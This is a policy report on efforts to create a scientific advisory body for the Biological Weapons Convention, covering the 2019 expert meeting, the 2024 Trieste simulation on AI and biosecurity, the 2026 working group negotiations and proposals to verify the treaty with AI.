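The 2016 review conference failed to agree on a programme for the following years, and the expert meetings, which had been held every year, stopped until August 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *Experts Debate Biological Weapons Challenges*. A new programme for 2018 to 2020 gave science two of the twelve meeting days each year. Governments asked delegates to review benefits and risks "with a particular attention to positive implications" and chose genome editing as the special topic for 2018.

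States Parties submitted 12 working papers to the 2018 science meeting. BWPP's *MX2 wraps up scientific developments, look to MX3 on national implementation* (2018), a daily bulletin from a civil society project that follows the treaty, reports that delegates received the draft report just before lunch on the last day and adopted it in mid-afternoon with some spoken amendments. Governments had asked for a factual account of the discussion, which is much quicker to agree on than an assessment.

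#### AI at the 2019 meeting

Delegates discussed AI at the next science meeting, on 31 July and 2 August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Ninety-six States Parties attended, and three independent experts spoke as guests. The official record, the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019), lists who spoke on each of the four topics and ends each entry with the same sentence, "Various views were expressed during the consideration of this agenda item."

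Those views appear only in an annex by the chair, Yury Nikolaichik of Belarus. Delegates had discussed how AI, digital technology and biotechnology were merging, noted large effects on health, industry and agriculture, and wanted biologists and computer specialists to work more closely together. The meeting recorded that the annex "had not been agreed and had no status". According to Lentzos, papers in which the 2018 chairs suggested possible outcomes had been contentious, and the 2019 chairs wrote none.

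At the 2019 meeting, one delegation proposed a sentence recommending a committee to assess relevant science and advise States Parties. Some delegations could not support it for procedural reasons and others disliked the wording, so the chair put the sentence in the annex. Most delegations, with the notable exception of Iran, wanted some new body or type of meeting, but they disagreed about the body's mandate, members, chair, funding and name.

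The last science meeting in the series took place in September 2021, a year late because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Speakers presented two sets of findings on a possible advisory body, one from the InterAcademy Partnership and the Federation of American Scientists and the other from UNIDIR. By that autumn most States Parties supported an advisory forum in principle, and in 2022 the Ninth Review Conference agreed to develop one.

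### Why so little came of it

A scientific finding needed consensus at a meeting of experts, then at the annual Meeting of States Parties, and then at a review conference before it could change anything. Delegates who raised AI in August 2019 could therefore expect no decision before the next review conference, which was due in 2021 but which the pandemic delayed until late 2022. In 2021 the United Kingdom proposed letting the annual meeting take decisions itself, but governments were divided.

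The expert meetings also struggled to produce findings worth agreeing on. In 2016 the InterAcademy Partnership listed the meetings' faults, which Revill and colleagues summarise. Governments fixed the topics for five years at a time. Non-specialists did too much of the talking, and visiting scientists found it hard to explain what their field meant for the treaty. Specific questions from governments went unanswered. At the OPCW, by contrast, the Director-General can put such questions directly to its scientific advisory board.

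Governments wanted different things from a review, a political obstacle that better science would not have removed. In UNIDIR's survey, 16 of 17 non-aligned states rated international cooperation an important or essential subject for a review body, compared with 7 of 16 Western states. In 2019 some governments insisted that any new body be considered together with progress on other parts of the treaty. Revill and colleagues concluded that a review body was unlikely to win consensus except as part of a wider package.

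The meetings had some value. Lentzos described the 2019 science discussion as generally interactive and detailed, and in 2021 many states backed the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. Delegates presumably took some of what they learned home, but that is much harder to trace than a rule change.

### Three designs for a standing body

In 2021 Revill and colleagues drew up three possible designs and estimated what each would cost.

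| | Limited group | Open-ended group | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 20 to 30 experts nominated by states | One or two experts from any state that wants to send them | An open meeting, then a committee of 20 |
| Who sets the questions | Review conference; chairs of the yearly meetings can add topics | Review conference sets the mandate; states can submit questions in between | Left open |
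| Meetings each year | One of a week, one of three days | One of a week, then drafting online | An open week, then three days for the committee |
| Result | Technical report, with recommendations where appropriate | Technical report, with recommendations where appropriate | Factual report, which the committee turns into analysis and recommendations |
| Estimated yearly cost | $405,090 | $319,030 | $399,873 |

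Members of a small group would serve for several years and learn what the treaty needs, but 25 people can't cover all of biology. An open group could cover more of it, but its changing membership would make it harder to write advice that governments could use. The hybrid combines the two but takes more organising. The choice may matter less than governments assume, because a small board would need temporary groups of outside specialists and many states would never send anyone to an open meeting. In the survey, 23 respondents preferred limited participation and 12 preferred some form of open participation.

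Each estimate includes $188,580 for one more full-time official in the BWC's support unit. That is nearly half the cost of the limited and hybrid designs and well over half the cost of the open one. The open design looks cheapest partly because most states would pay for their own experts. None of the estimates includes interpretation. A session of the OPCW's board costs only about $45,000, but the OPCW already has the building and the staff. Under any of the three designs, many States Parties would pay less than $100 a year if they split the cost on their usual scale, so cost is a weak explanation for why the BWC has gone more than 40 years without such a body.

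### The exercise in Trieste

The InterAcademy Partnership and the US National Academies set out to test the hybrid. Masresha Fetene, a co-president of the partnership, called it the model that most States Parties seemed to agree on, according to *IAP convening Global Biosecurity experts in Trieste* (2024). The organisers had planned one meeting but realised that a hybrid needed two.

The organisers held the open stage online on 14 November 2023, in two sessions with the same agenda to suit different time zones. More than 75 experts from 40 countries took part, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*. For the small-group stage, 38 participants from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, and the organisers invited 20 more to observe online. Both stages were by invitation and under the Chatham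 House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear without revealing who said it.

The organisers asked the group to explore how AI might affect biosecurity and international cooperation under the BWC. Peter McGrath of the InterAcademy Partnership chaired the group. Jonathan Forman, a former science policy adviser at the OPCW, took the same role in the imaginary BWC body. Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, who co-wrote the 2022 warning about toxic molecules, was one of the four vice-chairs. A scientist from the Pasteur Institute of Iran was one of the two rapporteurs, although Iran's government had been the main sceptic in 2019.

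The meeting opened with three talks. Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg covered the BWC and the state of AI regulation, and Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria described South African uses of AI, such as analysing images to monitor pests. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham explained what language models, biological design tools and automated laboratories could and couldn't do. After a general discussion, participants split into two groups. Each considered how AI could help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and then security.

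#### What the participants agreed

The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), the technical report of the meeting, notes that AI produces digital designs, and that anyone who wants a weapon still needs a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. Participants knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. They thought attackers might find older methods easier, and that worry about AI could distract governments from more likely threats.

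Participants gave most attention to protein design, which they judged immediately relevant to the BWC. Software that helps design a protein drug could also help design a toxin or a prion, a misfolded protein that causes disease. Participants also thought that AI might help someone redesign a known pathogen to infect a different species. They were concerned, too, that disinformation, including research papers with invented data, could weaken trust in the treaty and confuse the response to an outbreak.

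The benefits on their list included:

- screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can spot dangerous sequences
- tracking outbreaks and giving earlier warning of disease
- speeding up the development of vaccines and drugs
- summarising the reports that States Parties file each year to build confidence, if governments agreed to put them in a shared digital space

The groups came to opposite conclusions about international cooperation. One was that AI could narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries by making information easier to find and share. The other was that AI could widen it, because using the tools well takes money and expertise. According to the technical report, the optimistic discussion had considered access to the tools but not the cost of adopting and maintaining them. Diplomats could have used this finding immediately, since technology sharing is a constant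 source of argument under the treaty.

Part of the assessment soon became outdated. Participants had listed as a limit that protein design tools did not yet scale up to whole viruses. Nineteen months later, Arc Institute and Stanford researchers reported working bacteriophages with genomes generated by a different kind of model, trained on DNA. The group had expected some limits to ease and wanted continuous review of AI, perhaps as a standing item for a future advisory body. It also proposed a primer on AI for States Parties and a temporary working group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists to examine protein design.

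#### How the organisers thought it went

A separate procedural report, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), describes how the organisers set up the meeting. They found experts through national academies, referrals from States Parties and their own contacts. They put scientific credentials ahead of nationality, but also balanced the group by region, gender and career stage. For regional balance, they used the UN's five regional groups instead of the three groups in which BWC members usually negotiate. Participants wore personal name tags to emphasise that they did not represent their countries.

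Forman drafted the report overnight, and the group revised it and accepted a preliminary version before leaving. The final edits were made later by correspondence. The organisers estimated that an established board would need about a month for this. A standing BWC body could presumably work nearly as fast if governments wanted only a short summary of expert opinion.

The organisers mention few difficulties. Arranging visas for some participants took effort. The subject called for expertise well beyond the life sciences, and the organisers thought a real body would need social scientists too. The presence of observers, including diplomats, made the process more open but raised the question of how much of the discussion should stay confidential. The organisers concluded that the exercise had provided "compelling evidence" that an advisory body with an open part and a limited part was feasible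 and beneficial. They were judging their own event, and the InterAcademy Partnership had already argued in Geneva in 2021 for such a body.

### What a two-day simulation can prove

The exercise shows that organisers can quickly recruit a varied group of experts and that the group can accept a common text in two days. Scientists from countries whose governments often disagree in Geneva, including Iran and the United States, worked on the same document. This is relevant to any government that doubts a small body could be both competent and geographically balanced.

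The organisers achieved it by removing most of the obstacles that had defeated earlier proposals. They chose the subject and the experts themselves and did not address regular funding. No participant had instructions from a government, and no government could block the text. The group also did not attempt recommendations, though 32 of the 42 governments in UNIDIR's survey wanted a review body to make them. In 2019, delegates had failed to agree because of a single sentence of recommendation.

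The evidence for the hybrid design is weaker than the organisers claimed. They argued that an open body identifies and refines topics, which a smaller one then examines in depth. But the Trieste meeting's topic was no narrower than that of the online meeting in November. The online meeting discussed the benefits and risks of AI for biosecurity, and the Trieste meeting added cooperation. According to the technical report, the Trieste groups raised many of the same issues as the online meeting. Both Trieste groups also answered all four questions, when they could have taken two each and examined them in more depth.

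The two stages did not closely match UNIDIR's hybrid design either. That design has a 20-member committee that turns other people's findings into advice, whereas the 38 participants in Trieste held a second general discussion. The online stage had fewer people than the 2019 expert meeting had delegations, and states could not send whomever they chose. The exercise was not compared with a single group doing all the work, so it can't show that the open stage added anything.

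A fairer test of the Trieste trial is whether it corrected the faults that the InterAcademy Partnership had found in the old expert meetings. It corrected one, because specialists did the talking, but others remained. The participants had no specific question from a government to answer, and they spent some of their time on regulation and data privacy. Forman led a brief discussion of who the advice was for and how they might use it, but only when the group was reviewing its report. Forman had put similar questions to BWC delegates in a 2016 presentation. An advisory body needs these answers before it starts work, since a diplomat and a government virologist would want quite different reports on protein design.

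A more demanding trial would have asked experts nominated by governments, including sceptical governments, to answer a narrow question that delegates in Geneva had agreed on, such as which protein design tools already produce working toxins. Delegates could then have tried to adopt a conclusion from the report. The trial might well have failed, but it would have shown whether the problem was choosing the experts, wording the question or accepting the answer.

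As announced in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Presentation of IAP 'Proof-of-Concept' exercise for a Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), the organisers presented the exercise to delegates at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 11 December 2024, more than nine months after the Trieste meeting. In 2016 the partnership had complained that the BWC struggled to bring what experts said at such events into its formal work. The diplomats negotiating an advisory body were already leaning towards a hybrid before the Trieste meeting, so the similar structure of the later draft text is not evidence that the exercise influenced them.

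## The negotiation of a science advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention

When the Trieste group met in February 2024, diplomats in Geneva had been working on a real advisory body since 2023. At the Ninth Review Conference in December 2022, States Parties had created a working group, open to all of them, to strengthen the treaty in seven areas ranging from science to verification. They had also decided to develop two mechanisms "with a view to establishing" them, one to review relevant science and advise governments and the other for cooperation in peaceful biology. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces these decisions.

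Under the 2022 wording, the science body can be created only after the working group recommends a design by consensus and a review conference or special conference adopts it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, later said that states had come close to setting up both mechanisms there but were not ready.

The group received 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026. States Parties urged it to finish before the end of 2025, but it did not. When its December 2025 session closed, the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft, and about half the text was agreed. The group met for an extra week in February 2026, using days meant for August. When it met again on 17 August, it had ten of its 60 days left, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports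 by Richard Guthrie.

### The design on paper

Under the draft of 1 October 2025, the science body would have two permanent parts. Every State Party could send one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of each topic. If all 190 states sent someone, each expert would have about seven and a half minutes to speak over four six-hour days. The group could collect views and examples from many countries, but it would have little time to analyse them.

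A Reporting Committee of 25 experts would do the analysis, meeting twice a year for three days each time. It would use the Review Group's text to write an annual report with findings and recommendations. Members would come from universities, research institutes, biotechnology companies and defence organisations, and would serve as individuals. Together with the Review Group's four days, this would give science ten meeting days a year, compared with two under the programme for 2018 to 2020.

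To study a narrow question, the committee could recommend a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outsiders. Its chair could invite further specialists from industry, which would be the easiest way to bring in AI developers. Three new officials would support all this work. The body's mandate would lapse unless the next review conference renewed it.

Each part of the body would adopt its texts by consensus and include minority views in them, so an expert who disagreed would have less reason to block a whole report. The OPCW's board follows the same practice, but a Review Group could have more than a hundred members.

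Delegations changed several of these rules during 2026. The main sources for the changes are Guthrie's reports and the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript of the 18 August discussion.

| Part of the design | October 2025 draft | Position at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review Group | Four days a year, in person or online | In person in Geneva |
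| Reporting Committee | 25 members, two three-day meetings | Up to 25 members; informal online meetings also allowed |
| Temporary groups | Up to 15 members, for a limited time | Wording on "a specific time" agreed |
| Chair and vice-chairs | The annual Meeting of States Parties appoints them | The Review Group would appoint them from its members; some wording open |
| Topics | Review conference sets broad themes; annual meeting can assign topics within them | Review conference assigns topics; States Parties can approve others |
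| Reports | Yearly, to the annual meeting | Yearly, to States Parties, through the Review Group; a five-year compilation for the review conference |
| New staff | Three | Number left blank in February |
| Renewal | At the next review conference | The same, with the words "by consensus" in dispute |

The support unit circulated the latest version of the draft, Rev.7, on 27 August. CBW Events' document catalogue, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, lists it as the fourteenth version since the start of December 2025.

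#### Starting from nothing

Delegations have had trouble working out how the committee would get its first members. In February 2026 they moved towards a two-step procedure, in which the body's chair would choose a list from governments' nominees and the review conference would adopt it as a package. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) pointed out that the chair would have to be in office before the conference, but the body can't have a chair until the conference creates it. Many delegations also wanted to draw the committee from the Review Group, which would not exist yet either.

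Guthrie saw a strong case for a one-off arrangement. In August, Meyer warned that the group might need to find ways for the Tenth Review Conference, in 2027, to put decisions into effect immediately, because those decisions could otherwise have to wait for the Eleventh, in 2032.

### How long advice would take

Suppose that the body is running and that in mid-January 2029 a developer releases a model that designs working toxins far better than earlier ones. If the review conference has already assigned a topic such as AI and protein design, the October 2025 timetable works like this:

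1. **By mid-February,** the chair circulates an agenda, at least 30 days before the Review Group meets. Any member can add an item that falls within the group's mandate.
2. **By mid-March,** the Review Group holds its four-day meeting, which should take place within 90 days of the annual meeting the previous December. It adopts a broad review and sends it to the committee.
3. **Between then and the autumn,** the committee meets twice and agrees on findings and recommendations.
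4. **In mid-December,** the annual meeting receives the report, 11 months after the model's release.

Governments might see the findings sooner, because the draft set no dates for the committee's two meetings and let the support unit post findings online. A committee that finished by June could publish about five months after the release, although governments would not formally discuss the report until December.

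The wait is much longer if nobody chose the right topic in advance.

| Situation in January 2029 | Who must act first | Report reaches the annual meeting | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic already assigned | Nobody | December 2029 | 11 months |
| New topic within an agreed theme | Annual meeting, December 2029 | December 2030 | 23 months |
| New theme | Review conference, late 2032 | December 2033 | 59 months |

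A temporary working group would be slow to set up. The committee could recommend one only after its first meeting of the year. States would then have to approve the group, and later its members, through a silence procedure, in which a written proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. The group would also need money before it could start. Nobody in the BWC design has the OPCW Director-General's power to put an urgent question to the experts. The OPCW's board answered the Director-General's request on Novichoks in 62 days.

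The changes made in August 2026 could shorten the wait or lengthen it. If States Parties can approve an extra topic in writing between meetings, a subject missing from the list in January could still reach the Review Group in March. But if the Review Group has to discuss the committee's report before governments receive it, a report finished in the autumn would wait until the group's next meeting the following March, extending the wait from 11 months to about 14. Germany raised this problem on 18 August, when Iran proposed that the group consider the committee's five-yearly report. The compromise delegations reached the next day kept the phrase "through the Review Group" but, as far as the public reports show, did not settle whether the group would review the text or just forward it.

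All these dates also depend on annual meetings continuing. The 2022 decision, as quoted in the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), provides for them only from 2023 to 2026. The Tenth Review Conference would have to schedule more.

A committee with six meeting days a year could not study many subjects in depth, so choosing topics well would matter more than working quickly. AI would have to compete with other subjects. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, a commentary for UNIDIR, Khotcholava (2026) argued that measures to strengthen the treaty must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel. A broad topic such as "AI and biology", assigned every five years and interpreted generously, would allow the quickest response to a new AI model.

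### Who can ask, and who can refuse

At the start of the August session, Meyer took two disputes out of the public discussion so that work on other paragraphs could continue. The disputes were about what the annual meeting is allowed to do and which decisions need consensus.

The argument over the annual meeting was sharpest over reports. Under an earlier draft paragraph, the committee would prepare a report every year "for consideration by the review conference". The United Kingdom objected that a body meant to advise on emerging science would save up five reports for one conference. The United States proposed sending a report to the annual meeting every year, with support from France, Germany and South Korea. Singapore also wanted yearly reports. Panama pointed out that nobody expected governments to wait five years before approving cooperation projects.

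Russia argued that Article XII of the treaty assigns the review of science to review conferences and had not changed. It also saw the American proposal as an indirect way to decide the annual meeting's powers. Cuba and Iran also opposed giving the annual meeting this role. Iran wanted the committee to report to the Review Group, which would then advise the review conference. A government without a seat on the committee has reason to prefer this arrangement because it could have an expert in the Review Group.

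Russia reads Article XII accurately, but the article does not prevent states from discussing science between review conferences, as they did every year from 2012 to 2015. The compromise gives each side something, with a yearly report for states and a compilation for the review conference. It does not specify what the annual meeting could do with a report.

#### Consensus

Under the October 2025 draft, experts would need consensus to adopt reports, and the review conference would need it to choose broad themes. Delegations disagree about how much further the requirement should go. On 18 August they agreed to a paragraph under which review conferences would assess the body and decide whether to renew it, except for the words "by consensus". Those words would let a single government end the body after one five-year term by withholding agreement, though governments might insist on consensus even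 if the words were removed, as BWC review conferences normally do.

Consensus protects states that expect to be outvoted, but its drawback is greatest when states choose topics for the experts to examine. A state could keep a technology it did not want examined off the list without giving a scientific reason.

Russia tied other paragraphs to this question. It declined to confirm text on the body's leadership, topics and replacement members until other delegations confirmed a paragraph elsewhere in the draft that it said they had already accepted in informal talks. Meyer told Russia that it was alone in this. But Russia had a point about consistency, because several delegations had publicly refused on the first day of the session to confirm wording they had accepted in private.

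### Who the experts would be

A 25-seat committee would have room for about one State Party in eight. In the public debate, Niger asked for a committee "reflecting" equitable geographical representation, because the draft's wording, "with due reflection of", required only an effort. Algeria, Iran, Panama, South Africa and Thailand were among those that backed representation in some form. On the last day of the session, Uganda's delegate said that the country has many disease outbreaks and that it would be shocking for experts to discuss them without anyone from the places affected.

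The United States wanted to delete the references to geography and gender, and on 18 August it was the only delegation to refuse to join a consensus on them. It did not explain its objection in that discussion. Spain and Panama defended "gender balance" as long-accepted UN language, while Iran and Russia preferred a phrase about equal opportunities for men and women. The facilitator, from Pakistan, offered new wording on the final day, but Spain thought it weakened the reference to gender, and several African and Latin American states also wanted stronger text.

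In 2021, governments gave UNIDIR two aims, expertise and representation. These are easier to combine on a 25-member board than on a very specialised committee, because the board needs many kinds of biologist. Outbreak experience in Uganda is also relevant expertise. But a strict regional quota could make it harder to fill the few seats that need AI specialists.

Delegations spent much of the same afternoon on conflicts of interest. Under the draft, each committee member would send the support unit a statement about any activity that could affect their impartiality. Canada said that scientists do this routinely, and Australia thought the rule would encourage good practice even though nobody could enforce it. The United States argued that governments should know the background of anyone advising them, and that a declared interest need not disqualify an expert.

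Meyer repeatedly asked whether, if an expert lied, the others would blame the scientist or the government that nominated them. Russia thought the nominating state's good faith was enough of a guarantee and worried that opponents could use accusations to block experts. India suggested making the statements voluntary and said the OPCW's experience had raised concerns about politicisation. Panama and Poland cited the OPCW in favour of the rule. Poland's delegate, referring to previous experience there, said they had never seen a state misuse the rule against a board member.

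Poland's evidence is one person's recollection, but India did not name a case either. At the OPCW, the Director-General can step in over a conflict, but the BWC would have no equivalent official. The British delegation proposed letting the chair of the relevant body review the membership of anyone who gave an incomplete statement, which would fill part of the gap.

### Who would pay

Under the October 2025 draft, States Parties' regular contributions would pay for the meetings and for the committee members' participation. They would not cover the experts whom governments sent to the Review Group, so although the group would be open, its participants might come mainly from countries that could afford the trip. Donors already deal with this problem at the negotiations, where Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union paid for 33 experts from developing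 countries to attend the August session.

The staff would be a larger commitment, with three officials costing about $566,000 a year by UNIDIR's 2021 estimate. The October 2025 draft was also unclear about what they would do. One annex assigned all three posts to science. Another justified three posts by the combined needs of science, cooperation and other new tasks, and gave a total of seven staff for the support unit, which leaves room for only three new people. In February, delegations agreed on the staffing paragraph but left out the number, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

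The draft would also make the unit's fourth existing post permanent. States Parties created it in 2022 for 2023 to 2027 only. If they reject the draft and do nothing else, the unit will shrink to three people.

### The price of cooperation

Many developing countries see the science body as half of a bargain, with the cooperation mechanism under Article X as the other half. Article X gives states the right to take part in exchanges of biological materials, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The October 2025 draft described a steering group of 20 states that would recommend projects, an open group that would approve them as a single package, and a fund of voluntary contributions. The steering group would also work with the science body to spot discoveries that could lead to new joint projects. In August, delegations reordered paragraphs so that the two mechanisms' texts matched.

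India reminded the other delegations that the fund had begun as one all states would pay for, and that supporters had accepted voluntary contributions to get agreement. The United States then objected to taking money from anyone other than States Parties, which would exclude foundations, companies and the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke on the question wanted to allow a wider range of donors. The Netherlands said it would be unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. Guthrie reported that the United States had not made its concerns clear and appeared to have changed its policy.

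#### Sanctions and export controls

Trade restrictions divided delegations most. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment or materials. Exporting countries want to keep the final say, because the same goods could help make a weapon. Iran and Cuba have pressed for language on "unilateral coercive measures", the diplomatic term for economic and trade sanctions.

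India and Norway led talks on a compromise text, which India presented on 20 August. It avoided the word "sanctions" and made the open group a place to discuss "opportunities and obstacles" in cooperation. Much of its language came from earlier review conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that meeting, the United States welcomed the progress but was not ready to agree. Australia wanted to replace "obstacles" with "challenges", but Cuba, Belarus and Iran wanted to keep the original word. The United States then proposed a sentence on the value of national export controls in preventing proliferation, while Iran suggested that the text on national rules cover export control regimes.

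By the following afternoon, one part of the dispute had narrowed to whether the text should say that the open group "may" or "will" produce a factual report on strengthening cooperation. The United States and Germany wanted "may", while Iran wanted "will". Delegations did agree that day on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers, after its drafters rewrote it to recall what earlier review conferences had said.

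Delegations have agreed each paragraph only provisionally, and none is binding until everyone accepts the whole report. Disputes that have no bearing on whether 25 scientists can assess a protein design tool can therefore hold up the science body. A state that cares most about access to technology would lose its strongest bargaining position by accepting the science body first, and states that most want the science body have the same reason to withhold agreement on cooperation. Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), a briefing from a network of scientists who work on disarmament, instead pairs science review with verification and a stronger institution. Separating science review from cooperation would simplify the package, but many developing states would probably refuse it.

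### The August 2026 session

The support unit marks text green when delegations have agreed on it in a formal meeting and yellow when they have agreed informally. On Monday 17 August, Meyer tried to turn the yellow paragraphs green, which had gone smoothly at earlier sessions. One delegation objected to the first paragraph, and others followed. Meyer ended the day early and told delegates to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

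The rest of the week went better. From Wednesday, small groups worked behind closed doors on clusters of related issues. The science group, led by Pakistan, settled the reporting schedule on the first day. It then brought back agreed wording on temporary groups, topics and committee membership, including an informal meeting of states to replace a member who leaves early. Some delegations had only one person available and could not follow several groups at once. On the last afternoon, Australia asked for time to study a text on confidence-building because it could not attend every group, but it accepted the text before the session closed.

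When the session ended on 21 August, 93.5% of the draft was green or yellow. On Tuesday morning, 90.6% had been green, meaning fully agreed, so the share of fully agreed text grew by less than three percentage points over most of the week. These percentages measure the length of the text, but the disagreements are concentrated in short phrases such as "by consensus". Meyer compared the work to climbing the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem. He also expected delegations to reopen some green text in December.

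Russia and Iran had raised the most persistent objections at recent sessions, according to Guthrie. Their ministers met the week before the August session and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC. But the other countries also disagreed among themselves in August. The United States was alone in its positions on donors and geographical balance, and it sided with Russia on several drafting points. Cuba opposed reports to the annual meeting, while Panama wanted yearly reporting.

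### December 2026

The working group's tenth and last session opened on 7 December and was due to end on 11 December. In a video message on the first day, Guterres said the treaty also lacked a dedicated mechanism for cooperation, The Brussels Times reported. The talks returned to the Tempus Building, a temporary structure at the UN's Geneva site. Guthrie had found that small groups worked better in August partly because that session was in the main building, with several meeting rooms one floor below.

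On the opening day the group still had to adopt its final report. These questions were open at the end of August, and no public report had yet recorded a settlement:

- which decisions in the new bodies need consensus
- what the annual meeting may decide between review conferences
- how the text should refer to geography and gender
- whether experts must declare conflicts of interest
- how many staff the support unit would gain
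- who may give to the cooperation fund, and what the text should say about sanctions

The annual Meeting of States Parties was due to follow from 14 to 16 December and set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference. Even if the working group adopts its report, the conference must still approve the science body. If the conference does so late in 2027, the Review Group could first meet early in 2028 and governments could receive the first annual report that December, six years after they decided to develop the body.

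Bencini, who left Geneva in August, told delegates that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". He thought they would then be back where they were in 2021, since nobody would repeat the work. Guthrie also doubted that governments would pay for another four-year process. He had heard individual delegates wonder whether to move the effort to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Science advice could support investigations of alleged use under the protocol. States would not have to negotiate a cooperation mechanism as well, because the protocol has no equivalent of Article X.

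## Proposals to verify the biological weapons ban with AI

The negotiators in Geneva are also discussing verification, the subject on which talks collapsed in 2001. Verification returned to the treaty's formal agenda for the first time in 20 years when the working group received its mandate in 2022, according to UNIDIR (2023). In September 2025 President Donald Trump proposed using AI to verify the ban. Researchers have been working on narrower tools.

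### Why biology is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can look for missing material, because removing plutonium from a store creates a gap in the accounts. This is harder with microbes because they reproduce. A bacterium that divides every half hour can become about a million in ten hours, so someone could take a trace from a vial, grow as much as they wanted and leave the declared stock unchanged. A state could also grow its weapons shortly before using them and never keep a stockpile for inspectors to find.

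Inspectors can learn little from equipment. The same machines and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, as Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary. Laboratories also routinely sterilise their equipment for safety, which destroys evidence. The BWC bans work according to its purpose, so an inspector who found a dangerous microbe would still have to judge why someone was growing it. Inspectors would also have a great many places to look, since about 17,000 institutions published biology papers in 2022.

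In 1992 and 1993, government experts studied ways to verify the ban and identified 21 possible measures. They concluded that none would be enough alone, according to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament.

### What the United States proposed

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead international work on enforcing the BWC and would develop "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification talks since 2001. Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons, and the White House published no plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026).

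In the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 22 October, the United States (2025) invited all countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for the BWC. Officials gave the fullest account at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, which they advertised as *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed several possible uses of AI:

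- helping governments complete their confidence-building reports, the voluntary yearly returns in which they describe relevant laboratories and activities
- flagging research that might be a problem
- monitoring supply chains and detecting biological incidents early
- improving investigations, including of who was responsible
- screening orders for synthetic DNA

DiNanno also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his last paragraph. The Trench reports that the speakers then sidestepped questions about how to ensure AI-assisted verification worked and maintain confidence in it.

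The United States submitted no working paper to that month's negotiating session. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper was from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities, according to CBW Events (2026). Nearly a year after the speech, the US government had apparently not said publicly what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen after an alarm.

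#### Who has joined

No government appears to have publicly joined a defined American project. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called Trump's initiative "brilliant", but he offered to join only a "general renunciation of biological weapons", according to AI Apps' *Russia supports Trump request to prohibit biological weapons*. The BWC already commits Russia to such a renunciation.

In October 2025, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance, welcomed concrete proposals and asked the working group to prepare for renewed multilateral negotiations (Shen, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian*). He did not mention the American plan. In multilateral negotiations, all States Parties would design the system together, whereas Trump had announced one that the United States would lead.

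A shared system might also be hard to reconcile with American policy on AI. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the United States predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements and rejected global governance of AI. These positions are compatible, because using AI to check a treaty is different from regulating AI. But other countries would probably want some control over software used to assess their laboratories.

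Experts disagreed mostly about whether the speech was worth pursuing. The Trench argued that it had no concrete concept behind it. Fluegel accepted the technical doubts but urged diplomats to use the rare presidential attention, for example by asking the United States to supply poorer countries with AI tools for biomedical research and confidence-building reports. This could also meet some of the demand for cooperation under Article X.

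### Monitoring a production process

VERIBIO, a research group at the University of Hamburg and the Technical University of Hamburg, is developing a way to monitor industrial bioprocesses, which use living cells to make products. It aims to detect weapons work during development or production, before there is an attack for the UN Secretary-General to investigate. According to the University of Hamburg's *VERIBIO*, the method should give early warning without exposing companies' confidential processes. The project's partners include the German biotechnology industry's association, the foreign ministry and a military microbiology institute.

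Anomaly detection software learns what normal data look like and flags data that differ. VERIBIO's researchers are using it to detect when a bacterial strain's "fingerprint" differs from the expected one, which might mean that someone has swapped the strain for one that makes a harmful agent (UNIDIR, 2026). The approach suits biological weapons verification because it doesn't need examples of weapons production, which are scarce. Inspectors might need to see only whether the strain matched, not the company's recipe.

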